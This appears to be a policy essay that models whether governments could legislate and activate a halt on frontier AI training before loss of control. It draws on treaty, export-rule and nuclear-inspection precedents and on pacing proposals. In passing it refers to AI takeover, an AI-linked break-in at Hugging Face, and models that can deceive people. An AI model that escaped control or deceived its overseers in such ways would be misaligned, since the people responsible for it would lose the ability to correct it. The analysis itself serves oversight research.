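The most recent AI rule to take effect quickly came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports. American law already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence for chips that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS filed the interim final rule on 16 November, and it took effect when it appeared in the Federal Register three days later. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

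How long the rule took depends on when the work began.

| Starting point | Date | Time until the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| BIS decides that cloud computing is outside its export rules | January 2009 | almost 18 years |
| BIS asks the public about cloud access used to develop AI | October 2023 | about 37 months |
| Commerce drops an earlier plan for licensing chip exports | March 2026 | about 8 months |
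| The press reports that officials are drafting the rule | 28 August 2026 | 83 days |

The law firm Wiley gives the first date in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and adds that BIS confirmed its position in 2014. The request for comments accompanied a wider set of chip controls (Baker McKenzie, 2023) and closed in December 2023. The AI industry's objections ended the March plan after little more than a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

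The best evidence for when drafting began is The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*, which reported in late August that a small group in the administration had been working on the rule "in recent weeks". If that means three to six weeks, the rule took between three and a half and four months to write and issue. The problem had been known for at least three years by then, but the politics changed in the autumn. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. But officials had begun drafting before Washington had agreed that something had to be done, so the scandal probably affected the last stage more than the first.

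Three things made the quick version possible. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the notice-and-comment requirements, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could skip them without arguing that there was an emergency. BIS had also been restricting advanced chips since October 2022, so it already had definitions, licensing staff and a list of restricted countries. Finally, the order came from higher in the government. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

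An agency writing a halt rule would have few of these advantages. Export law covers what leaves the country or is transferred abroad, not what an American company trains on its own computers in the United States. Tom's Hardware noted doubts in August about whether the Commerce Department had the authority to issue even the chip rule.

The rule also shows how much detail a limit on computing needs. The limit applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It counts separate data centres together if they are linked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster, because an operator could otherwise split the work between sites. It also applies when a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. A halt on frontier training would raise the same problems,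 and companies would try harder to get around the rules.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. That deadline is 173 days after the first report of drafting. Those that do not obtain one "face future export restrictions", so they lose access to new chips but can keep running their existing ones.

A rule can also remain in force for a long time without being enforced. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and model weights, in the last week of the Biden administration. It took effect immediately, on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells (2025). That May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months until the chip-access rule removed it. An assessment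 of whether a country was ready for a halt would therefore have to check whether officials intended to apply the rules, as well as whether the rules existed.

### One treaty from signature to inspection

One country's experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention shows the whole sequence. The treaty bans chemical weapons, and it also regulates private companies because many ordinary industrial chemicals can be used to make such weapons. Governments must declare which plants produce or use the chemicals listed in the treaty and let international inspectors visit them.

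| Step in the United States | Date | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Government signs | 13 January 1993 | |
| President Clinton sends the treaty to the Senate | 23 November 1993 | 10 |
| Senate approves it, 74 votes to 26 | 24 April 1997 | 41 |
| United States ratifies | 25 April 1997 | 0 |
| Clinton signs the implementing act | 21 October 1998 | 18 |
| Commerce proposes rules for industry | 21 July 1999 | 9 |
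| The rules take effect | 30 December 1999 | 5 |
| International inspections of private plants begin | May 2000 | about 4 |

The sequence took almost seven years from signature to the first industry rules. Ratification took more than half of that time. The other 32 months came after the United States was bound by the treaty, and it was breaking the treaty for most of them. Governments had to declare their chemical industries within 30 days of the convention's entry into force, so the US declaration was due at the end of May 1997. American companies had no legal duty to supply the information until the rules took effect two and a half years later.

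The inspections in particular required a statute. The Constitution protects businesses as well as people from unreasonable searches, so foreign inspectors could not enter a chemical plant without a warrant if its owner refused. The act created a warrant procedure and set penalties for companies that blocked inspections or failed to report. Inspectors checking a halt at an American data centre would need a similar law.

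Writing the act took up little of the 18-month wait for it. The Senate passed a version on 23 May 1997, four weeks after ratification. The House then attached the text to a bill on sanctions over missile sales to Iran, which Clinton vetoed in June 1998 because of the sanctions. Congress added the text to a huge spending law that October. If the House had accepted the Senate's text in May 1997, and Commerce had taken the same 14 months to finish the rules, the duties on industry would have been in place by the summer of 1998, about a year and a half sooner. The delay happened even though the chemical industry's main trade association supported the convention. Frontier AI companies might use a similar opportunity to delay a halt on purpose.

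The fastest precedents add up to a much shorter time. If Congress passed an implementing act in 45 days, as it did the PATRIOT Act, and an agency then put an interim rule into effect in 83 days, the time between the first report of the chip-access rule and its effective date, the two steps would take a little over four months. Giving companies the same 90 days to comply would bring the total to about seven months. This estimate is optimistic because both cases were unusually fast and built on earlier laws and drafts, and because the 83 days exclude the first weeks of drafting. It also assumes that no court suspends the rule.

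Britain passed its law before ratifying the same convention. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act on 3 April 1996, and the government ratified the treaty on 13 May. The Act came into force that September, seven months before the convention did, so officials already had their powers when Britain became bound. Waiting for Parliament helped delay ratification, but Britain still had a working law more than three years before the United States had its first industry rules.

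## Is the warning longer than the delay?

Nuclear inspectors have compared warning times with delays for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and it plans its inspections around how quickly a country could do so.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The IAEA starts with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. It then estimates the "conversion time", which is how long the country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate assumes that the country already has the factories, has tested the process and has built the rest of the bomb. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets a "timeliness goal" for each kind of material,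 which is how soon inspectors should detect that some has gone missing.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

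Every goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time in its row. A country that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have the weapon parts ready about three weeks before the next one, although it would still have to assemble the bomb. The goals also cover only detection, so they limit the recognition delay R but include no time for governments to respond.

The IAEA relies partly on deterrence, since a country that expects inspectors to catch it early may not try to build a bomb. It now writes a separate inspection plan for each country, based on how that country could obtain bomb material. But its 2022 glossary gives the same conversion times as the 2001 edition.

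### A year of breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was also meant to leave time for a response. Negotiators used "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Olli Heinonen, who had previously been in charge of the IAEA's inspections, described it in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015) as a combination of detection time and action time, the time others need to bring Iran back into compliance. His description amounts to the test W − R ≥ A, with breakout time as the warning.

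A rough version of the calculation needs only one division. Making one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work, and one of Iran's first-generation centrifuges does at most about 1 unit a year. So

breakout time in years = 5,000 / number of centrifuges

The 9,000 centrifuges that Iran was running in early 2015 would have needed about 6.7 months. The deal allowed 5,060, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), and those would have needed almost exactly 12 months. Starting with partly enriched uranium is much faster, so the deal also limited Iran's stockpile. JTA reported that Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz put the breakout time before the deal at two to three months, with the stockpile included.

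Experts disagreed about whether a one-year breakout time was enough. Heinonen thought that if Iran cheated openly, inspectors would notice within about two weeks and the IAEA's board would need another one or two weeks to act. If Iran cheated secretly, he thought the first laboratory results would take at least two months and confirming them at least another month. That would leave three or four months to act, apparently because he expected the terms then under discussion to give only seven or eight months of breakout time instead of twelve.

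Heinonen made a similar argument in the Washington Post with former CIA director Michael Hayden and Iran scholar Ray Takeyh. In their article, available as Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, they estimated that American agencies would need months to validate the evidence, the IAEA would need months to negotiate access to the sites, and the UN Security Council would need at least a few more. New sanctions could start only after that, and they would take time to hurt Iran's economy.

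Crisis Group saw little practical difference between 6, 12 and 24 months, because American forces already in the Persian Gulf could launch air strikes within days. The former US official Robert Einhorn thought six months would be enough to respond to an open breakout, according to Iran International's *US Officials*. Much of this disagreement was about A, the time needed to act, because sanctions take months to work while a prepared bombing raid takes days.

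Iran's breakout time later shrank anyway. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in July 2019 the IAEA began to confirm that Iran was exceeding its limits. By May 2025 American military intelligence put the breakout time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June, almost six years after the first confirmed breach. Governments had let nearly the whole warning go by before they used force. But Iran had not built a bomb, and in a public assessment in 2025 the United States still judged that it was not trying to. As the Arms Control Association points out, breakout time measures a country's capability, not its intent.

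### What AI lacks

Nobody can yet do a similar division for AI. The numerator would be the amount of automated research between some trigger and loss of control, and researchers have no agreed estimate of that. For the denominator, inspectors could count chips, but the number of chips needed for a given result falls as software improves. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so a stock check would not reveal the copying as it could reveal a theft of plutonium.

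Inspectors also choose their error rates in advance. When the IAEA plans its checks of nuclear accounts, it aims for a 90% or 20% chance of detecting missing material, depending on the case, and usually accepts a false alarm rate of at most 5%. No AI institutes have agreed on such figures for loss of control.

An AI conversion time would also keep changing, while the IAEA's estimates stayed the same for two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that if AI progress were exactly threefold a year, there would be plenty of signs that an agreement was becoming unstable. But a secret facility or a sudden advance in algorithms might give little warning.

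The closest thing to a breakout time for AI is probably the catch-up time in Gan's model of a pause between two rivals. If the pausing country can detect cheating within ten months, that is fast enough at the start of the pause, when a cheater needs 12 months to catch up, but too slow a year later, when the cheater needs only 8.61 months. Slow responses also reduce how long an agreement stays worthwhile for both countries. In Gan's main example, it stays worthwhile until month 18.9 if they can respond to cheating immediately, month 14.8 if they need one month, and month 10.9 if they need two. Although these figures do not carry over to loss of control, they suggest that an AI treaty's inspectors would have to detect cheating faster as a pause goes on.

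### Five warnings and four states of preparation

Even without an agreed conversion time, we can compare a range of possible warning times with the delays below. These delays come from actual cases, except for the one in the last row.

| Step | Fast precedent (months) | Ordinary precedent (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition (R) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Negotiation | 9 | 24 |
| Ratification and entry into force | 2 | 28 |
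| Statute | 1.5 | 9 |
| Agency rules | 3 | 41 |
| Order and shutdown | 1 | 1 |

The two recognition delays are roughly what a body would have needed in the Hugging Face case if it had waited for the independent report. One delay treats the break-in as the trigger, and the other treats the earlier internet access as the trigger. The other fast figures come from the Montreal Protocol, the 1963 test-ban treaty, the PATRIOT Act and the chip-access rule. The ordinary ones come from the Council of Europe's AI convention and from the medians for seven treaties, five statutes and 16 agency rules. The month for the order and shutdown is an assumption, because no government has halted frontier training.

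The statute and rules can run in parallel with ratification, so only the longer of the two counts:

A = negotiation + the longer of (ratification) and (statute + rules) + order and shutdown

American analysts treated Iran's steps in the same way. They thought Iran would need a year to make the uranium and a year to make the rest of the weapon, but could do both at once, so they expected a bomb to take about a year.

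| Starting point | Fast sum | A, fast | Ordinary sum | A, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 9 + 4.5 + 1 | 14.5 | 24 + 50 + 1 | 75 |
| Signed only | 4.5 + 1 | 5.5 | 50 + 1 | 51 |
| Ratified without domestic law | 4.5 + 1 | 5.5 | 50 + 1 | 51 |
| Fully prepared | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ratifying early saves no time in these calculations, because the statute and rules take longer than ratification at either speed. It would save time if the legislature waited for ratification before starting the statute, as the US Congress in effect did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country that had only signed would then need 7.5 months at the fast speed or 79 months at the ordinary speed. Ratifying early also removes the risk that the treaty never enters into force.

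The next table shows the months left over (W − R − A). The first number in each cell uses the fast precedents, and the second uses the ordinary ones. A negative number means the halt comes too late.

| Warning (W) | No treaty | Signed only | Ratified without domestic law | Fully prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −15 / −77 | −6 / −53 | −6 / −53 | −1.5 / −3 |
| 6 months | −10 / −72 | −1 / −48 | −1 / −48 | +3.5 / +2 |
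| 1 year | −4 / −66 | +5 / −42 | +5 / −42 | +9.5 / +8 |
| 3 years | +20 / −42 | +29 / −18 | +29 / −18 | +33.5 / +32 |
| 10 years | +104 / +42 | +113 / +66 | +113 / +66 | +117.5 / +116 |

One month of warning is too short even for a fully prepared government, because recognising the danger alone takes more than a month. If officials recognised it in 9 days, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face, they would have about three weeks left to issue the order and shut the machines down.

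The AI Futures forecasts imply at most about six months of warning if the trigger is a Superhuman AI Researcher. That is enough time to activate the halt only with full preparation. A government that had signed the treaty and then matched the fast precedent at every step would still be a month late.

With one or three years of warning, whether a partly prepared government can activate the halt in time depends on its speed. Under the ordinary process, three years is enough only if the government is fully prepared. Ten years is enough in every column. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is slightly more than ten years away, so someone who shares Erdil's view could reasonably think there is time to start from nothing.

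These margins are probably too generous. Every case behind them finished except one of the seven treaties, so they mostly leave out the chance that a step fails. Adding medians also tends to understate the total when each step has a small chance of a very long delay. And the sums include no time for building a system to verify the halt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that testing and setting up such a system would take substantial time, and that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could make verification much harder.

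### When both times are uncertain

Nobody will know W or A exactly in advance, so a planner might prefer a probability to a yes-or-no answer. Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that the usable warning, W − R, has a median of 12 months and a 10% chance of exceeding 48. Suppose also that the activation delay, A, has a median of 48 months, close to the ordinary 51 above, and a 10% chance of exceeding 96.

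Suppose also that the two are independent and lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. A lognormal distribution suits durations because it excludes negative values and allows for occasional very long ones. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.2816 standard deviations above the median.

1. The logarithm of the usable warning has a standard deviation of ln(48/12) / 1.2816 = 1.082.
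2. The logarithm of the delay has a standard deviation of ln(96/48) / 1.2816 = 0.541.
3. The first logarithm minus the second also follows a bell curve. Its mean is ln(12/48) = −1.386, and its standard deviation is √(1.082² + 0.541²) = 1.209.
4. The halt is in time if this difference is at least zero, which is 1.386 / 1.209 = 1.146 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of that is about 13%.

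Suppose preparation cuts the median delay to one month, with the same relative spread, so that the delay has a 10% chance of exceeding two months. The mean in step 3 becomes ln(12/1) = 2.485, which is 2.055 standard deviations above zero, and the halt is in time about 98% of the time. If a government only shortened its median delay to 12 months, to match the median warning, it would be late half the time. To be in time 90% of the time, it would have to cut the median delay to about two and a half months.

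The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Median delay 48 months | Median delay 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, lognormal | 13% | 98% |
| Correlation of +0.5 between the logarithms | 7% | 99.6% |
| Correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms | 17% | 96% |
| Same medians and 90th percentiles, much fatter tails | 14% | 92% |
| 1-in-10 chance that the halt never happens | 11% | 88% |

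A correlation ρ between the usable warning and the delay changes step 3 by subtracting 2ρ × 1.082 × 0.541 inside the square root. The correlation would be positive if governments acted faster when they had little time and more slowly when they had a lot. With a 48-month delay, most successful halts depend on an unusually long warning, so acting slowly during long warnings lowers the chance of success from 13% to 7%. The correlation would be negative if distrust between governments slowed both their recognition of the danger and their ratification of the treaty, because the usable warning would then tend to be short when the delay was long.

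As a severe test of fatter tails, the table replaces the bell curve with a Cauchy distribution, which makes extreme values far more common. The chance of failure hardly changes for an unprepared government. For a prepared one, it rises from 2% to 8%, because very short warnings and very long delays both become more likely.

The last row reduces each original probability by a tenth to account for risks such as a court blocking the halt or a president refusing to order it. For a well-prepared government, these risks could matter more than the length of the warning.

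### Is policy too slow?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei made the common argument that AI moves too fast for governments. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He thought this might be only a year or two away and worried that the first policy measures were at least a year behind. He also gave a reason for the delay other than inefficiency, which was that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so a law written then might have burdened companies and still missed the worst dangers.

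Amodei compares the speed of Congress with the time left until very powerful AI arrives, much of which may come before a treaty's trigger. For the warning itself, adding R to each A above gives the shortest that would be enough:

- With no treaty, governments need 16 months of warning at the fast speed or 78 months at the ordinary one.
- With a signed or ratified treaty but no domestic law, they need 7 months or 54 months.
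- With everything prepared, they need 2.5 months or 4 months.

Governments with no treaty would therefore be too slow if the warning were shorter than 16 months, even working at emergency speed. If it were longer than six and a half years, they would have enough time even at their ordinary speed, provided no step fails. Between those limits, the outcome depends on which speed they work at. For governments with a treaty but no domestic law, the limits are seven months and four and a half years.

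The same month, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applied the argument to treaties. It called for the option of a coordinated pause that developers could verify, and cited the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as an example of a verification system. But it warned that such systems took decades to build, and "We don't have that long." Decades may be right for the trust and technology behind that treaty, since the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on nuclear weapons in 1969. But the talks on intermediate-range missiles started in 1981, and the treaty took effect less than seven years later, in 1988. Even that is much longer than the warning in any of the fast-takeoff forecasts.

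An AI pause would also be harder to verify, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, says that Anthropic understated the difficulty and never mentioned China, whose participation a global pause would need.

The usual reply is that states move faster when convinced of a danger. Quartz reported that Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its statement, pointed out that fierce rivals had still managed to limit nuclear weapons. Finke argues that states accepted IAEA inspections, which were expensive and intruded on their sovereignty, because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly thought there had been at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war.

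That crisis is a fair test of the reply, because it convinced both leaders about as thoroughly as any warning could. It ended on 28 October 1962. The 1963 test-ban treaty took effect just over 11 months later, although it required much less of both countries than an AI halt would and diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required most of its members to accept IAEA inspections, took effect in March 1970, more than seven years after the crisis. The leaders' conviction probably sped up both treaties, but a six-month warning would have been too short for either.

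The time governments need to become convinced also counts towards R if it comes after the first sign. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. If it takes a disaster to convince them, they might then act at the fast speed but with very little warning time left.

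Governments can act within days when the power already exists and the order is simple. Goldstein describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. That order did not stop Anthropic from training better ones. The same month, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block the release of a dangerous model but would not let it stop the model's training. He hoped that public concern would lead to policies "much faster than usual", but even if Congress had passed his proposal within weeks, officials would have needed another law before they could order a halt.

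## Can the warning be made longer?

Governments could gain time by slowing AI development or by setting the treaty's trigger earlier. A slowdown lengthens the warning time W only if it happens between the trigger and the point of no return. A slowdown before the trigger postpones the trigger, and helps only if governments use the extra time to shorten the activation delay A.

### Waiting periods

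In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law for frontier AI with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human intervention or understanding, and he wants to prevent that.

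Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, as an experiment, for each of its models that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei said the company may lengthen the wait over time.

Research continues during the wait, because staff can keep using the previous model. The cost to the company depends on how far behind that model is. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that its research speed doubles every d months. A company that may only use models at least L months old then starts out at

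2^(−L/d)

of its full speed. The last row of the table uses the nine-month lag that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested in August.

| Wait | Speed if AI's research speed doubles every 6 months | Speed if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 95% | 85% |
| 60 days | 80% | 51% |
| 90 days | 71% | 36% |
| 9 months | 35% | 4% |

These percentages show only the initial effect. Slower research also makes the next doubling take longer, so the older model is not as far behind and the company recovers some of its speed. Still, the same wait slows the company only a little when progress is moderate and much more when it is explosive. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

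In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by about 2 months and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay SAR by about 2 weeks and TED-AI by about 4 weeks. These figures are medians of wide distributions.

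The figures for the longer wait also depend on the rule starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might make several smaller improvements and use each one immediately. The starting date is also optimistic. If Congress had begun work on the day Amodei published and moved as fast as it did on the PATRIOT Act, it would finish in mid-January. If it took nine months, as is typical of the ordinary statutes, it would finish at the end of August, when a SAR might already exist. Companies could start waiting sooner without a law, but so far Anthropic has chosen a wait of 14 days.

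*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate delays to superintelligence, a later milestone. It reports a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. These results fit Lifland's but do not independently confirm them, because they come from the same model. Small changes to such a model can affect the forecast more than the policy does. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a variant in which AI is slower to learn which research results have real value. That change alone delayed TED-AI by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, which is at least four times the effect of the 60-day wait.

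Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's median estimate is that this delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect. The gain is small because the company's other research continues, so its methods will have improved by the time pretraining begins.

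The six weeks may be more useful for improving security. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If governments made security a condition of a halt, this work would shorten the time needed to activate one, even though it barely changes the warning time.

### Limits on computing power for research

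Companies could also give a smaller share of their chips to research that makes AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on that share. In its example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, such as safety. Under a cap, most of the 64% would go to customers and safety.

Such a cap needs a way to check how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job its chips run, classify the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Classification is the hard part, since some safety research also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, but admit that many cases are unclear.

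They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say a year probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested stricter shares, with at least 70% for customers and at least 25% for safety research that the company publishes, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. They thought the US government could require something like this with almost no preparation. That may be true of the technical work, but officials would still need the legal power.

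*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research computing, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on each training run in case a company evades the others. The tax could rise with harms that build up gradually, while the caps are meant for dangers that might appear suddenly.

These limits would add more warning time if computing power drives most progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons. The doubling time would then rise from 3.6 months to 7.2. If the point of no return came two doublings after the trigger, W would increase from about 7 months to 14. But the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, and the possibility of such an explosion is the main reason to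 expect a short warning.

Another possibility is to increase safety research without slowing capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that does this by taking computing power from customers. In one example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, within a percentage point of the result for the best policy tested that also cuts capability research. However, the regulator in the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so the comparison does not include a long slowdown. Taking computing power from customers could make a halt less necessary, but it would not add to W, because new capabilities would still arrive on the same dates.

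### The gain against the legal delay

In the earlier comparison, governments acting at their ordinary speed needed 54 months of warning if they had a treaty but no domestic law. The table compares each modelled delay with that figure.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Milestone delayed | Share of 54 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days | dangerous capabilities | less than 1% |
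| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | 4 weeks | TED-AI | 2% |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | 3.5–5 months | TED-AI | 6–9% |
| 15% cap on research computing from January 2027 | about a year | intelligence explosion | 22% |

Only part of this delay extends W. If the trigger is the arrival of a SAR, the longer waiting period postpones the trigger by about 2 months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months, so W grows by roughly 1.5 to 3 months. The AI Futures forecasts imply a W of 3 to 6 months, which would rise to 4.5 to 9 months. A fully prepared government needs 2.5 to 4 months, so it might be too late without the extension but would be in time with it. A government without domestic law needs 7 months even at emergency speed, so it might or might not be in time with the extension.

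If the trigger had been METR's report in early November, the whole delay would count, and W would rise from about 14 months to between 17.5 and 19. That is just over the 16 months that governments with no treaty need if they match the fastest precedent at every step. The extra time therefore matters most to governments that are already prepared or extraordinarily quick. None of these measures adds enough warning to cover the several years that ordinary legislation and rulemaking take.

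### Slower or stopped

Amodei now favours slowing down, but in his September essay he recalls thinking that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models then could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. On Lifland's figures, even the 90-day wait would provide less than half a year of that work.

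Amodei still rejects a general pause. He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to think they couldn't. Unlike the law he proposed in June, his current proposal would also let the government block a particular company's training if it posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over its use, because nobody can yet measure such risks well.

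Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. If Anthropic builds six more generations of models before it loses the ability to stop them, and no research happens during the waits, the company would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks fewer than six generations may be left. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days for superintelligence is less than half of the 84 days, because in their model research continues with the older system.

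Häggström's second objection is that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it unless competitors do too. Häggström argues that someone who might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. The strength of this objection depends on whether a company that waits alone delays the danger or just lets a rival reach it first.

Anthropic's measures have also been criticized for depending on the company's goodwill. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and should use the time to put serious preventive controls in place. A treaty also needs predictability, because governments cannot plan their legislation around a delay that a company may end at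 any time.

### Setting the trigger earlier

Take the hypothetical treaty that halts training when a model reaches a 40-hour time horizon. While horizons double every 3.6 months, the drafters can move the trigger n months earlier by dividing the threshold by

2^(n/3.6)

Gaining a year of warning would require lowering the threshold from 40 hours to about 4, but the best public models have already reached 27 hours. At the current rate, they passed 4 hours about ten months ago, so a treaty with a 4-hour threshold would require a halt on the day it took effect. Since models should reach 40 hours in about two months, lowering the threshold now would gain two months at most.

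Moving the trigger earlier gains more time if the original trigger is further away. A SAR may arrive between July and September 2027. If a treaty acted on the evidence available in December 2026 instead of waiting for a SAR, its trigger would come 7 to 9 months sooner.

A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, as the loose standard did in the earlier example. A 4-hour trigger would have halted training in early 2026. People have not lost control of AI since then, so critics could say that the halt had delayed progress by most of a year for nothing. Its defenders could answer that it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Neither side could prove its case, because a halt stops development of the models that would have tested the prediction.

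Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, would accept the false alarms. Grace thinks that stopping AI too much would do tiny harm compared with stopping it too late, and that people are unlikely to fail to restart something so valuable. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes the contrary argument that a pause that begins and ends before the most dangerous period may add no time within that period, and may even shorten it. Such a pause also stops people from learning when the period will come. This objection is strongest against a short halt, because a halt that lasted until researchers had solved the safety problem would not end too early.

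Weak evidence also attracts little political support. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) believes that avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months, but recommends lobbying Congress and the president for it only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happens in the next six months. Until then, the AI companies and California look like better targets. If someone this worried thinks the evidence of 2026 is too weak to persuade Washington, a treaty triggered by similar evidence would probably be hard to negotiate.

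Drafters could partly avoid this problem by attaching a milder duty to the early trigger. IFP, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research now. If a company exceeded one, incentives would encourage it to shift resources from that research to other work, such as new applications. A treaty could use a threshold like this for a slowdown and keep a higher one for the halt. A false alarm would then do less harm, and officials would have practised recognising a trigger before they had to order a halt.

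### Halting without a trigger

If drafters keep lowering the trigger, it eventually disappears, and the halt begins as soon as the treaty takes effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². These limits are deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would prohibit training a similar model.

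MIRI gives several reasons for not waiting:

- Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so any later trigger might come after the danger has arrived. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares waiting to driving towards a cliff in fog.
- Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, and that requires more intrusive inspections.
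- Chips spread, and states may build secret data centres, which makes a later halt harder to verify.
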